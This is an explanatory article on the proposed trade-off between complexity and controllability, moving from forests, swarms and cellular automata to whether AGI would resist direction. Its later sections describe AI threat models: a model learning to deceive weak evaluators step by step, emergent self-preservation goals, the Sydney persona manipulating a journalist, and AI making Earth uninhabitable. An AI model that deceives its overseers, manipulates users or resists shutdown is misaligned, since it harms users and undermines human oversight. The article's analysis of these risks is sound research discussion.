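# The trade-off between control and complexity in highly capable systems

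## What the question asks

The trade-off between control and complexity is a proposed limit on how far people can direct highly capable systems. Ecosystems and economies do a great deal that people value, but people have trouble steering them towards chosen ends. Some writers on complex systems and on artificial intelligence suspect that the complexity that makes such systems capable also makes them hard to direct. If they are right, the same should hold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. Others doubt the general claim, or accept it for ecosystems and economies but doubt that it applies to AI.

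Forests show the contrast on a small scale. A native forest stores carbon, holds soil in place, supplies water and shelters many species, with no one in charge. A timber plantation grows more wood but does less of nearly everything else. *The biodiversity and ecosystem service contributions and trade-offs of forest restoration approaches* (Hua, Bruijnzeel and colleagues, 2022) draws on 264 studies from 53 countries to compare the two. Plantations held about 33% less biomass above ground than uncleared native forests, protected soil from erosion 61% less well and yielded 13% less water. The species living in them were on average 30% less abundant. Plantations had more than three times the wood volume of restored native forests of similar age, though that figure is based on only 20 comparisons. The Nature-based Solutions Initiative, in its summary of the study, attributes the greater volume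 to fast-growing species that grow tall and straight, helped by fertiliser and weeding.

An owner also wants to be able to predict roughly how much wood a forest will produce, but Hua and colleagues measured only the amount. *Experimental evaluation of herbicide use on biodiversity, ecosystem services and timber production* (2021) describes how intensive land management often aims to limit natural variability, such as competing plants, browsing animals and disease, so that the valuable species produce at an even rate. Managers may not achieve this, but the aim explains why an owner would remove so much of what a forest does.

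### Complexity, capability and useful work

Complexity means many interacting parts whose joint behaviour nobody can work out by examining each part separately. *A General Methodology for Designing Self-Organizing Systems* acknowledges that the word has no general definition, but engineers use one much like this. *A Complexity Primer for Systems Engineers* (2015), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), reserves "complex" for systems whose important properties cannot be understood by considering the parts in isolation, and gives a transportation network as an example. Ecosystems and markets are complex adaptive systems, a type of complex system whose parts adjust to one another and to attempts to change them.

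A system can have many parts without being complex. Buchli and Santini (2005) point out in *Complexity Engineering* that a hydraulic piston contains an enormous number of molecules, but engineers have designed it so that it moves along a single line and the pressure of the liquid fixes its position. *Measuring complexity* (2019) lists disorder, feedback and a lack of equilibrium as conditions for complexity, alongside large numbers of elements and interactions. It distinguishes these conditions from the emergent properties they produce, which are what people usually have in mind when they call something complex.

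That separation helps with an objection that one reader raised to *Complex Systems Are Hard to Control*, an essay by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. The reader wrote that the title is weakly circular if "complex" partly means "hard to understand". The reader is right about that definition, but if we first identify complex systems by their interactions and feedback, and only then ask how well people can steer them, the claim that they are hard to control could turn out false.

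Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can do. A complex system is not necessarily a capable one. Much of the interest in complex systems comes from self-organisation, in which interactions among the parts produce order that nobody specified from outside. Buchli and Santini credit self-organisation with robustness and adaptability, but their examples also include riots, avalanches and cascading failures in power grids.

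Useful work is output that serves a purpose people chose. A forest's holding of its soil becomes useful work when, for example, a town downstream wants to keep silt out of its reservoir. The native forest does more useful work than the plantation by the town's standard, but less by the sawmill's. The owner in the forest example gave up most of what a forest can do to get one product, so the example does not show that complex systems are useless to people with plans.

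### What it takes to be in control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers who warn about losing control of AI seldom define control. They propose a definition broad enough to cover a thermostat's owner, a schoolteacher and a government. Someone is in control if they can set goals they could plausibly attain and then attain them reliably. This excludes travelling faster than light, which is not plausibly attainable, and winning a fair lottery, which nobody can do reliably. The outcome must also depend on someone's actions. It would be odd to say that humanity controls the sunrise just because it can count on the sun rising tomorrow.

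A system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening to reach its goals reliably. A thermostat that keeps an office within two degrees of 20°C does this with a sensor, a rule and a heater. The equipment also needs enough capacity to handle whatever disturbs it. For this requirement, Chin and colleagues borrow cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that require different ones. The thermostat would fail if its heater were too weak for a blizzard or if it read the temperature only once a year.

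When the parts of a system have their own goals, those goals have to fit the whole system. A delivery company sets routes and pays bonuses, rather than controlling the driving directly, so that drivers have their own reasons to deliver the parcels. When snow closes a road, the company has to give them a different task. A plantation owner meets the same requirement more bluntly, by removing the plants and animals that eat the crop or compete with it.

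Control in this sense comes in degrees, and it is always control of some particular goal. The owner who can count on the timber may have no control over the birds. Chin and colleagues give the case of a shepherd who, with a dog, can move a flock where it needs to go without governing each sheep at every moment. They count that as control, and it is control by the goal-based definition. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, had used nearly the same picture in *Out of Control* (1994) to illustrate a lack of control. He listed "noncontrollable" among the drawbacks of swarm systems, his term for collectives such as beehives and economies, because one can only guide them as a shepherd drives a herd, by pushing at a few crucial points and exploiting the animals' fear of wolves. The two accounts agree on what the shepherd can do and differ only on whether to call it control. A fair amount of the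 dispute over complexity and control is a similar disagreement about terms.

### Prediction, understanding and stability

People often argue that a system is uncontrollable by showing that it is unpredictable. Steinhardt calls a system hard to control if it resists outside feedback or responds to it unpredictably. But a system can be predictable or controllable without being both. Anyone can predict the sunrise, but nobody controls it. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without a weather forecast. A controller does need some model of what it acts on, a point Chin and colleagues take from earlier work in cybernetics, but a thermostat only needs the model "heating makes the room warmer", and feedback then corrects errors that nobody foresaw.

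The difference matters because some limits on prediction are firm. *The Power of Intelligence* argues from chaos theory that uncertainty at the scale of atoms can grow until large-scale motion becomes unpredictable, however intelligent the forecaster. Other processes may be computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn their outcome is to run them. Someone may still be able to steer a process despite these limits. In the discussion under *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter observed that a good planner would choose plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable things.

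Understanding is a harder case, because some people include it in the definition of control. Kelly separated the two, arguing that people can grow, eat and even improve tomatoes without knowing exactly how a tomato cell works. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) defends a standard of "meaningful human control" that grew out of debates about autonomous weapons. This standard requires people both to understand how an AI system reaches its decisions and to be able to intervene. The concern is responsibility, because it is hard to say who should answer for a weapon's actions if nobody could follow what it was doing. That is a good reason to want understanding, but it does not make understanding part of control, because such a definition would imply that no farmer before modern biology controlled a crop.

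Stability can make a system harder to control. Steinhardt recalls that for parts of the COVID-19 pandemic the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, hovered around 1 because people grew more careful when cases rose and less careful when they fell. No one had chosen that number, and many policies meant to lower it had surprisingly little effect.

### The argument and who accepts it

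With these terms in place, the argument about AGI runs as follows.

1. High capability needs complexity of the kind found in ecosystems.
2. Complexity of that kind resists direction.
3. An AGI would be highly capable.
4. So an AGI would resist direction.

The third premise is close to true by definition, but "highly capable" has to mean the same thing there as in the first premise, and its meaning can easily shift. A rainforest is capable in that it sustains thousands of species, while an AGI would be capable in that it could draft a contract or prove a theorem. These two kinds of capability may not require the same kind of internal structure.

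In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) accepts all three premises. He concludes that any AGI agent will necessarily be a complex adaptive system because he models general intelligence on animals and defines it as an agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf in almost any situation. The first premise needs little further argument under that definition, but it needs evidence if AGI is defined by the intellectual work it can do, because such a system might or might not be a complex adaptive one.

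In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) defend a claim related to the first premise. They argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, meaning it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. They also want people to guide such systems towards knowledge that humans can understand and use, so they do not treat the second premise as settled. In *The Next Evolution*, a survey of ideas about self-reproducing machines, Taylor and Dorin partly support each side. They think machines cope better with unknown environments if they can learn or evolve, which favours the first premise. But they also expect that replicating machines designed for manufacturing and controllability would have less need to evolve, and that engineers will probably get those working sooner.

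The view that complexity reduces control requires only the second premise, so someone can hold it about fisheries without having an opinion on computers. Applying that claim to AI requires the first premise too. People who think an intricate system can be directed reject the second premise or accept only a mild form of it, but they can still accept the other two. Advocates of partial control usually accept all three premises but disagree about how much control remains. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects the conclusion outright. It treats AI as a tool that people can keep control of without technical breakthroughs, and it doubts the picture of AI as a highly autonomous, species-like being, which is much of what makes the argument persuasive.

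### How much resistance?

"Resists direction" could mean that directing a system takes a lot of effort or resources, that it works only to a limited extent, or that it is impossible. Evidence for the first claim doesn't show that direction is impossible.

If directing a complex system is difficult but possible, people can get what they want from it by putting in more effort or accepting less capability. Buchli and Santini describe this trade-off in terms of variables. If engineers constrain *N*<sub>c</sub> of a system's *N* variables, the self-organisation left to exploit disappears as *N*<sub>c</sub> approaches *N*. They advise fixing a few variables and letting the system determine the rest. Kelly's rule of thumb is similar: build clockwork where the job demands supreme control, a swarm where it demands supreme adaptability, and a hybrid for most things in between. He also wrote that wherever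 the word "emergent" appears, "there disappears human control", but the rule is the more considered statement. For AI, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) holds that open-ended systems trade control for creativity and so need guidance that people continually update.

If highly capable systems can be directed only to a limited extent, some goals will stay out of reach whatever resources people commit. Minai takes this view, ruling out complete alignment and near-total control even in principle. He proposes "bounded alignment" instead: behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, though not necessarily the best possible. He compares this to what people expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals. This concedes less than it seems to. Chin and colleagues argue that nobody has absolute control of anything, since no system can counter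 every possible disturbance, so imperfection alone does not distinguish an AGI from a thermostat. The important question is which goals are out of reach and whether people can do without them.

*Lenses of Control* takes the most pessimistic position. It presents a theory in which an AGI inevitably has unintended consequences, and evolution-like pressures then override any goals its makers gave it, including compatibility with human survival. It advises against building AGI. *The Control Problem* is more guarded. It refuses to accept that control is possible without formal reasoning from sound premises, but grants that the problem could be solvable and merely very hard. Ecoffet and colleagues (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, leave the question unresolved for open-ended search, a process such as evolution that keeps producing new things without a fixed target. They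 acknowledge that predicting what such a search will produce may seem intractable, but suspect that it contains higher-level regularities that people could exploit.

The phrase "no free lunch" refers to two different ideas in this debate. The no-free-lunch theorem proves that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. No-free-lunch reasoning is the looser claim that a gain in one property, here complexity, requires a loss in another, here control. The theorem involves neither complexity nor control, so the looser claim needs other support. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* objects to one popular use of that claim, in which Kelly and the writer Erik Hoel infer limits on artificial intelligence from the constraints on evolved brains. The essay argues that many of those constraints are specific to organic brains, and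 a machine need not share them.

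## The case that complexity costs control

### Kelly's swarms

The best-known version of the case is in Kelly's *Out of Control*, which draws its main examples from living things, economies and computer networks. Kelly describes two extreme ways to organise many parts. In a clock, the parts act in sequence, each one moving the next. In a swarm, such as an ant colony, thousands of parts act at once, each reacting to its neighbours and surroundings, with none in charge. Kelly thought every real system was a mixture of the two, with a factory nearer the clock and the telephone system nearer the swarm.

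He credits swarms with five benefits. They adapt to circumstances nobody planned for, can evolve, survive the loss of parts, can keep building on their own growth, and produce novelty. He also lists five drawbacks. Swarms waste resources and start slowly, and people cannot fully control, predict or understand them.

Kelly thinks a swarm's strengths and weaknesses come together because the same features produce both. A swarm can survive losing some of its members because it has spares, but keeping spares is wasteful. Small causes can have large effects in a swarm, which makes it inventive but hard to predict. Kelly remarks that this novelty is fun in a video game but would be a national emergency in air traffic control. The parts can respond to new conditions without waiting for orders, but then an outsider has no one at the centre to give orders to. Clockwork has the opposite strengths and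 weaknesses. *Engineering complex systems* gives the example of an elaborate mechanical watch, which people can understand one piece at a time but which may stop altogether because of one key defect.

Kelly argues that people never had to weigh these drawbacks in plants and animals, because they grew up with them and had no alternative, but that they can choose with machines. They had already accepted duplicated routes, computer worms and local outages on the internet, which then had about 17 million computers, in return for flexibility and a network that would not fail as a whole. Kelly bet that people would choose differently with autonomous robots and give up some adaptability to keep them from wandering off. His rule of thumb about when to use clockwork, a swarm or a hybrid is based on this reasoning. His own summary in an online edition of *Out of Control* is milder than the book's title.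 He writes that people must "relinquish some of our total control" to get the power of lifelike machines. He later argued that fears of a superhuman AI takeover rest on assumptions without evidence.

Kelly's reasoning is plausible, but he supports it with examples, and he acknowledged that nobody had systematically examined how much each feature of a swarm contributes. He also defines swarms partly by their lack of imposed central control, so by definition a swarm has no authority in charge. That doesn't mean someone outside the swarm can't steer it, and the shepherd in his own example does. Kelly may be right that people can only slightly tweak an economy from within, but that is a claim about economies, which a definition can't settle.

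### Constrained and unconstrained variables

Buchli and Santini tried to make the idea more exact by describing what they call the self-organisation–specification trade-off. An engineer has to specify what a machine should do, but specifying every detail leaves no room for the parts to organise themselves, so the benefits of self-organisation are lost.

Buchli and Santini divide a system's *N* variables, chosen at whatever level of detail suits the purpose, into *N*<sub>c</sub> that the engineer constrains and *N*<sub>u</sub> left to the system's own dynamics, so that *N* = *N*<sub>c</sub> + *N*<sub>u</sub>. They regard conventional engineering as the limiting case in which *N*<sub>c</sub> approaches *N*.

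One of their examples is a logic gate, a tiny circuit on a computer chip that takes two input voltages and produces an output voltage. In an AND gate, the output is high only if both inputs are high. The electric charges inside could do far more than this. Near the point where the gate switches, they fluctuate, oscillate and flip back and forth, which are signs of self-organisation. Designers avoid that region by applying fields so strong that these effects become negligible. The hydraulic piston, another of their examples, works on the same principle.

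Even when an engineer wants only control, suppressing or ignoring interactions has a drawback, because they can return under conditions nobody planned for. Buchli and Santini give cascading power failures and congestion in communication networks as examples.

Buchli and Santini's advice to fix only a few variables comes from the physics of pattern formation, where many interacting parts often settle into collective behaviour that a few quantities can describe. A pan of oil heated from below can form regular rolling currents, and the cook can start or stop them with one knob, without controlling individual molecules. They think engineers have to design the interactions so that the free variables support the constrained ones, and can't expect a useful result from just removing most of an existing machine's controls. They also note that in traffic, crowds and ecological engineering, people often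 have little choice over which variables to constrain.

### Does the count measure control?

Counting constrained variables can understate how much control a person has over a system. For example, a person works the switch of the leftmost of five lamps in a row. Every minute, each of the other four lamps takes the state that the lamp to its left had a minute earlier. Only one of the five variables is constrained, but the person can produce any of the 32 possible patterns by entering it backwards. To get on, off, off, on, on from left to right, they set the switch to on, on, off, off, on over successive minutes.

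Now suppose the lamps are independent, and the other four stay as they are. The counts are still *N*<sub>c</sub> = 1 and *N*<sub>u</sub> = 4, but the person can reach only two patterns because the lamp they control no longer influences the others.

The first row also shows why it matters whether the goal is to reach a state or to hold it. The person can have any pattern they like at noon, but a minute later it will have moved along. They can hold only two patterns all afternoon, all on and all off. The number of constrained variables is one in either case, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

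Another problem is that the distinction between constrained and unconstrained variables is "somewhat subtle", as Buchli and Santini admit. In their example, a single voltage in a logic gate restricts the behaviour of a vast number of charges. *N*<sub>c</sub> is tiny if we count only the voltage, which makes the gate look almost entirely self-organised, but it is close to *N* if we count everything the voltage restricts. Buchli and Santini count everything restricted, which fits their argument but requires someone to know how the system works before counting.

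*N*<sub>u</sub> is no better as a measure of self-organisation. Four lamps are free in both rows, and neither row organises itself in any interesting way. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) recalls Ashby's point that an observer can call whatever state a system tends towards "organised", and the system then counts as self-organising. This makes the problem worse, because almost any dynamical system would qualify. It is more useful to ask when the description helps.

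The principle is still right about the extreme case, where people set every variable and nothing is left for the parts to determine. But this is nearly true by definition, and most real systems fall between the extremes. For those systems, the principle doesn't show that each added constraint reduces adaptability, or that each variable left free reduces control. Buchli and Santini thought it should be possible to demonstrate the trade-off in a simple model with an adjustable number of constraints, but they left that for later work.

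### What later engineers made of the trade-off

*Rebooting Neuromorphic Design* (Ganesh, 2020) applies the principle to brain-inspired computer hardware. Some of this hardware uses memristors, electronic components that are small and efficient but vary from one to the next. The usual approach adds circuits to read and adjust every connection, so *N*<sub>c</sub> is far larger than *N*<sub>u</sub>, and the approach gets harder and more expensive as the hardware grows. Ganesh proposes putting a few constraints on the network as a whole and letting the individual connections vary.

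Ganesh's example is reservoir computing. Signals enter a network whose internal connections stay fixed, and training adjusts only the connections to the output. The network's memory of old signals has to fade, and a common way to do this is to keep its spectral radius below 1. The spectral radius is a number that roughly indicates whether signals circulating in the network grow or die away. A network of 100 fully interconnected units has 10,000 internal connections, and countless settings of them satisfy this condition. Ganesh wants to let the internal connections keep changing under a similar condition, but he had not yet identified one. If he is right, a single constraint on the whole can replace thousands of constraints on the parts, which is another reason not to measure control by the number of constraints.

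Other engineers think design and self-organisation are at least partly compatible. *Guiding the Self-organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes guided self-organisation, a field in which researchers try to steer a system's own dynamics towards a desired configuration. Fromm, in *On Engineering and Emergence*, quotes the researcher Bruce Edmonds, who thinks design and self-organisation "do not sit well with each other" but adds that engineering can enable self-organisation as well as constrain it.

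Li, Ren and Lu (2026), in *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*, turn this into a hypothesis. They expect that a little constraint makes a system more controllable, more repeatable and easier to specify formally, but that tightening it further makes the system less adaptable. They illustrate this with an invented example, based on effects reported elsewhere, in which a swarm of drones meets a fallen tree. Under the strictest rules for avoiding obstacles, all the drones dodge together, start to oscillate and fail to cover the area. With the constraint reduced by about 40%, they scatter and regroup within three seconds. Li and colleagues also ran small pilot experiments, with 50 runs of one task and 60 of another, but say these only checked whether the method works. In the first task, changing the strength of the constraint made hardly any difference. They want at least 1,000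 runs before judging the hypothesis, so they were still planning a test 21 years after Buchli and Santini proposed a simple one.

Engineers' practical experience suggests that directing a complex system is possible but laborious. Fromm finds no formal method for working back from the behaviour people want to the local rules that would produce it, so he recommends guessing, simulating and revising. The computer scientist Edgar Codd worked this way when he designed a self-reproducing pattern on a grid of cells. He chose some elementary behaviours, wrote rules for them piece by piece on a computer, and backed up whenever a rule had bad consequences. He succeeded with eight possible states per cell, down from 29 in John von Neumann's earlier design. Because Codd's pattern did what he intended, his experience supports only the weakest reading of "resists direction", that directing a complex system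 takes a lot of work.

Engineers tend to recommend a compromise: a few firm rules, with freedom inside them. jofr (2011), in *Emergence and Engineering*, compares this to an employment contract, which binds the employee to certain duties without dictating every movement. Frei and Di Marzo Serugendo (2012), in *The future of complexity engineering*, report some success with groups of robots. Swarm-bots, one type, can link up using grippers and carry broken members to a repair area. But Frei and Di Marzo Serugendo still list the controllability of self-organising systems as an open challenge. They also mention the more modest goal of ensuring at least what such a system will avoid doing. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, doubts that people can be sure of even that in general.

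### The donkey and the cart

Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, describes technology as harnessing things that exist in the world for human purposes. He sees a basic trade-off in this. Nature is full of systems that do amazingly complex things, but people may be able to use only a small part of what they do. A donkey has complicated processes going on inside it, but people use it for the simple job of pulling a cart. Wolfram thinks computer programs are similar. Someone who picks programs at random will find many that behave in elaborate ways. A few of those will be useful, for example for generating numbers that look random, but the rest have no known human purpose.

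The example shows that a system's useful work can be much less than everything it does, but not that the driver has poor control of the cart. The driver steers with a pair of reins while the donkey balances, places its feet and digests its food without instructions. A driver who had to direct each muscle could not drive the cart. In Buchli and Santini's terms, a small *N*<sub>c</sub> works well here because of everything in *N*<sub>u</sub>.

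Wolfram's stronger argument is about prediction, and it depends on computational irreducibility, the lack of any shortcut to a process's outcome. A well-known illustration is Rule 30, a cellular automaton. This is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, which all update together at every step according to a fixed rule. To apply Rule 30 to a cell, check two statements:

- The cell's left neighbour is 1.
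- The cell itself, its right neighbour, or both are 1.

The cell becomes 1 if exactly one statement is true and 0 otherwise. Starting from a single 1 with 0s on both sides, the first five steps are as follows.

| Step | Cells, from the first 1 to the last | Centre cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 0 0 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 |

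At step 1, for instance, the centre cell and both of its neighbours are 1. Both statements are true, so the centre becomes 0 at step 2. The table is easy to continue by hand, but the centre column (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1) has no obvious pattern. If Rule 30 is irreducible, finding the centre cell at step one million takes about as much work as running the rule a million times.

Wolfram derives irreducibility from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that nearly all processes whose behaviour isn't obviously simple perform computations of equal sophistication. A brain or computer trying to predict such a process is then no more sophisticated than the process itself, so it can't systematically find the outcome in fewer steps. *Can AI Solve Science?* applies the same limit to any AI built to make the predictions. But the principle is a conjecture. Wolfram (2017) concedes in *A New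 Kind of Science* that it "might not be true" and that Rule 30 might be doing something fundamentally simpler than a hurricane or a brain.

### What a guarantee costs

Wolfram applies this to the problem of building a system that will never do anything bad. If the system's behaviour is irreducible, nobody can work out all the consequences of its rules in advance, so it could always surprise people. He argues that the only systematic way to rule out surprises is to make the system reducible, but then it can't use "the full power of computation". Wolfram states the trade-off more clearly than the other writers here because he identifies what people gain (a guarantee), what they give up (some of the computation) and why.

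The claim is less sweeping than it sounds, because Wolfram also holds that every irreducible system contains endless "pockets of computational reducibility", features that people can predict without running the whole process. The table has two: the first and last cells in each row are always 1, and the row grows by one cell on each side at every step. Anyone can therefore predict the position and value of the pattern's edges after a million steps without knowing anything about the centre.

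People can also impose a predictable feature on a system from outside. If a lottery uses Rule 30 to draw its numbers, the organisers can add a last step that discards anything outside the range from 1 to 49. This guarantees that every number drawn will be in that range, and the organisers don't have to predict any draw or change Rule 30. The method works because checking the range is easy. Guaranteeing that a system never gives bad medical advice is much harder, because recognising bad advice may take as much knowledge as giving good advice. Guarantees are therefore hardest to make for features that are hard to check.

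The predictable features may not be the ones people care about. Fromm points out that forecasters can predict tomorrow's weather well and the seasons roughly, but do poorly in between. That is not much help to someone planning a wedding next month. It is also unclear how much useful work needs irreducible computation. Wolfram thinks that recognising images and writing ordinary text involve fairly shallow computation, so systems might do those jobs nearly as well without the full power of computation.

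### From "cannot predict" to "cannot direct"

In Wolfram's summary, people can set such systems on a path but then have to "wait and see". This fairly describes a system that nobody touches after starting it. But people who direct a system usually keep intervening, and researchers have studied how much that helps in cellular automata.

In *Regional Controllability of Cellular Automata as a SAT Problem*, Bagnoli, Dridi and Fatès (2025) consider a controller who can set the cell just outside each end of a region at every step, but can't directly change the cells inside it. Under Rule 30, this controller can take the region from any starting pattern to any target pattern.

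This is because flipping a cell's left neighbour always flips the cell's next value, whatever the other cells are doing. The controller's choices at the left end therefore travel through the region one cell per step and never fade out. Suppose the region has three cells, all 0, and the target is 1 0 1. The controller can leave the right-hand end at 0 and use only the left.

| Step | Controller's choice at the left end | Region after the step |
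|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 0 1 |

Only the first choice has time to reach the farthest cell, so the controller uses it to give that cell the right value. The second choice then sets the middle cell, and the third sets the nearest. The same method works for a region of any length and takes one step per cell. Bagnoli and colleagues give a longer example, in which a computer program finds a way to turn 010001 into 101010 in seven steps.

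The controller has to look only a few steps ahead. Irreducibility rules out shortcuts, but a controller with a fast enough computer can simulate those steps in full by running the rule before they happen. So people can direct Rule 30 even if it is as unpredictable as Wolfram believes.

The most predictable rules are almost impossible to steer in this way. Under Rule 0 every cell becomes 0, and under Rule 204 no cell ever changes. Bagnoli and colleagues found that, in a region of nine cells under either rule, the controller could get from a random start to a random target only about 0.2% of the time, because changes at the ends have no effect inside. The earlier *Toward a Boundary Regional Control Problem for Boolean Cellular Automata* (Bagnoli, El Yacoubi and Rechtman, 2016) reports that when researchers tried to make one automaton copy another, chaotic automata were easier to control than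 those that could settle into several different patterns.

These results don't show that complexity is harmless. Of the 88 essentially different rules of this simple kind, only ten are fully steerable from the ends. Rule 110, which can in principle carry out any computation, isn't one of them. Its controller could reach 79% of targets in a region of nine cells, 71% with 11 cells and 60% with 13. Bagnoli and colleagues conjecture that for every rule outside the ten, the share falls towards zero as the region grows. If so, steering a large region from its edges will usually fail, whether the rule's behaviour is simple or complex. In all ten steerable rules, influence passes reliably from at least one end to the cells inside, as it did in the first row of lamps. These rules range from Rule 30 to Rule 170, which only shifts the whole pattern along by one cell.

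The controller also has advantages that nobody has with a forest or an economy. It knows the exact rule, nothing disturbs the cells, and, under the 2016 paper's assumptions, it can measure their state at any time. These advantages matter a great deal under Rule 30 because errors can spread through the region just as instructions do. In the three-cell example, if the first cell flipped back to 0 after step 1 and the controller didn't detect the change, the region would end at 0 0 0 instead of 1 0 1. Reaching a pattern is also easier than keeping it. With three cells, the controller can reach all eight patterns but can keep only three of them unchanged, even using both ends.

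If people cannot fully predict a system, it does not follow that they cannot direct it. That inference is more reasonable when they can't see what is happening, can't act in time, or can't undo their first mistake. A controller who fails to produce a pattern under Rule 30 can start again from wherever the cells ended up, but someone who releases a predator on an island may not get a second attempt.

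## The case that general AI would pay the same cost

Developers can read every number inside a neural network, just as the controller of Rule 30 can read every cell, but they usually can't tell from those numbers what the network will do in a new situation. Some writers take this as a sign that AI is similar to ecosystems and economies. Steinhardt expects problems and suggests ways to reduce them, while the systems theorist Forrest Landry and his collaborator Remmelt Ellen think that an AI able to maintain itself would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable.

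### Neural networks as complex adaptive systems

Steinhardt considers deep neural networks, the models behind today's chatbots, to be complex adaptive systems, with their weights and layers as the parts. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one artificial neuron affects another, and during training all the weights change together, each in response to the others. If he is right, the most capable AI that people know how to build is already complex, so there is no need to prove that high capability requires complexity in general.

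He traces the difficulty of control to emergence and feedback. Because of emergence, failures can come from the system as a whole, so there may be no faulty part to replace. Feedback among the parts can cancel out a change or magnify it. For example, a city that builds a highway to relieve congestion may end up with more of it, because the empty lanes attract new drivers.

Engineers normally make a machine safer by testing it until it works reliably, dividing it into modules so that a fault stays in one place, and adding backups. Steinhardt doubts that these methods carry over to complex systems. A government can test a campaign message on many audiences, but a counterculture may still form in response to it. Modules in a complex system don't stay separate. The branches of the United States government were meant to check one another, but over time they adapted to each other and found ways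 to extend their powers. Backups help a system survive damage, but they also make it harder to change. If a city closes one street, for example, drivers take the next one. Neural networks often learn several copies of the same function, which makes it harder to work out what is happening inside them.

One reader fairly objected that Steinhardt never asks how much worse the American government would have behaved without its separation of powers. His example shows that modules are imperfectly separated, but imperfect separation may still be much better than none.

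Steinhardt worries most about emergent goals, which are outcomes that a system keeps moving towards although nobody set them. An ant colony finds food and protects its nest, though each ant only follows simple rules. A company may announce one mission while its managers launch projects, get promoted and then abandon the projects. He sees self-preservation and growth most often, in bureaucracies as much as in biology. These goals are hard to remove because they are not in the official mission or any one member's wishes, so changing either may have little effect.

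### Parts that want nothing

Steinhardt accepts that the comparison is weaker because the weights in a neural network, unlike drivers, managers and ants, don't pursue their own goals. He has two replies.

Steinhardt first suggests that agents could form at a level between the neuron and the whole network. He compares this to obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which a compulsion acts like a small agent inside the brain, producing reasons to obey it and resisting efforts to get rid of it. The comparison makes such agents conceivable in a network, but it isn't evidence of how often they would form. Steinhardt also mentions that compulsions respond to professional treatment, so even this example is better evidence that control would be difficult than that it would be impossible.

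His second reply is that a network in use becomes part of a larger system that contains agents. Users, for example, try to get round a chatbot's safeguards. If writing assistants make one style of prose easier to produce, that style may become the norm, and both the users and the next generation of models will have adapted to it by the time anyone objects. This reply is more convincing because it doesn't depend on what happens inside the network. But it changes the conclusion, because it attributes the resistance to the society that uses AI, which could resist direction even if each model did exactly what its user asked.

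Drivers and weights also differ in who directs their adaptation, which neither reply addresses. A driver adapts to a new road to reach her own destination, whatever the city wanted, while training changes a model's weights to improve a score chosen by the developers, who are the people seeking control. The weights also usually stay fixed once the model is in use, so it can't adapt to a correction as drivers adapt to a road. Resistance can still arise if the score differs from what the developers want, or if the system keeps learning after they release it.

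Writing in 2023, Steinhardt said that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in deep networks, though he expected them. His more modest evidence was that developers had noticed some important behaviours, such as sycophancy, only after running large-scale automated tests, and that the chatbot persona Sydney had tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife.

### One attempt or many

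The reader who called the essay's title circular also complained that nearly all its examples are single attempts, such as a city building one highway or a park releasing one predator. The reader's point was that people who really want control can try again and use what they learned. Defining complexity by interactions and feedback answers the circularity objection, but the objection about single attempts matters more because it concerns whether the examples support the claim at all.

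A failed attempt at control matters more if it makes the next attempt harder. A city that finds its new highway full has lost money, but it can still charge a toll the next year and adjust the price as it watches the traffic. Steinhardt points out that a low dose of antibiotic, by contrast, leaves some bacteria alive, and the survivors can evolve resistance, so a series of weak attempts can be worse than none. He thinks the same could happen in AI training. If developers start with evaluators who make many mistakes and gradually bring in better ones, a model could learn to fool the first group and then improve its deception step by step. He would rather start with good oversight, so that any successful deception would require a large jump from the model's existing behavior.

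Repeated attempts therefore make control possible when mistakes are reversible and the system doesn't learn the wrong lessons from them. Steinhardt has shown that some systems fail to meet these conditions, but not that AI systems generally do. Much of his advice assumes that developers can shape a model with the right methods. For instance, he suggests training models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point and to comply with being shut down.

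The same reader noted that GPT-4 wrote some of the essay's examples and arguments, and took this as evidence that such models are easy to control. That evidence covers one goal, producing a passable list on request, while Steinhardt is concerned with goals that are harder to specify and check.

### Searching without a target

Open-ended search makes the gap between what people want and what they reward much wider. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* describes three levels at which aims can come apart:

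- The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, such as a general AI that helps people and doesn't hurt them.
- The explicit incentives are what the algorithm actually rewards.
- The agent incentives are what the agents produced by the search end up pursuing.

In an ordinary directed search, the explicit incentive is close to what the experimenter wants. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is only a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. An experimenter hoping for intelligence might reward simulated creatures for surviving and reproducing, because that is roughly how intelligence arose on Earth. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter's role to regulating an economy or allocating research funds, because the experimenter influences the results indirectly.

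They use biological evolution as a case study by pretending that its ideal objective was to produce beneficial general intelligence. Evolution's explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce, yet it produced people, who acquired incentives of their own. Hunger helped people survive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Birth control lets people act on sexual desire without having children.

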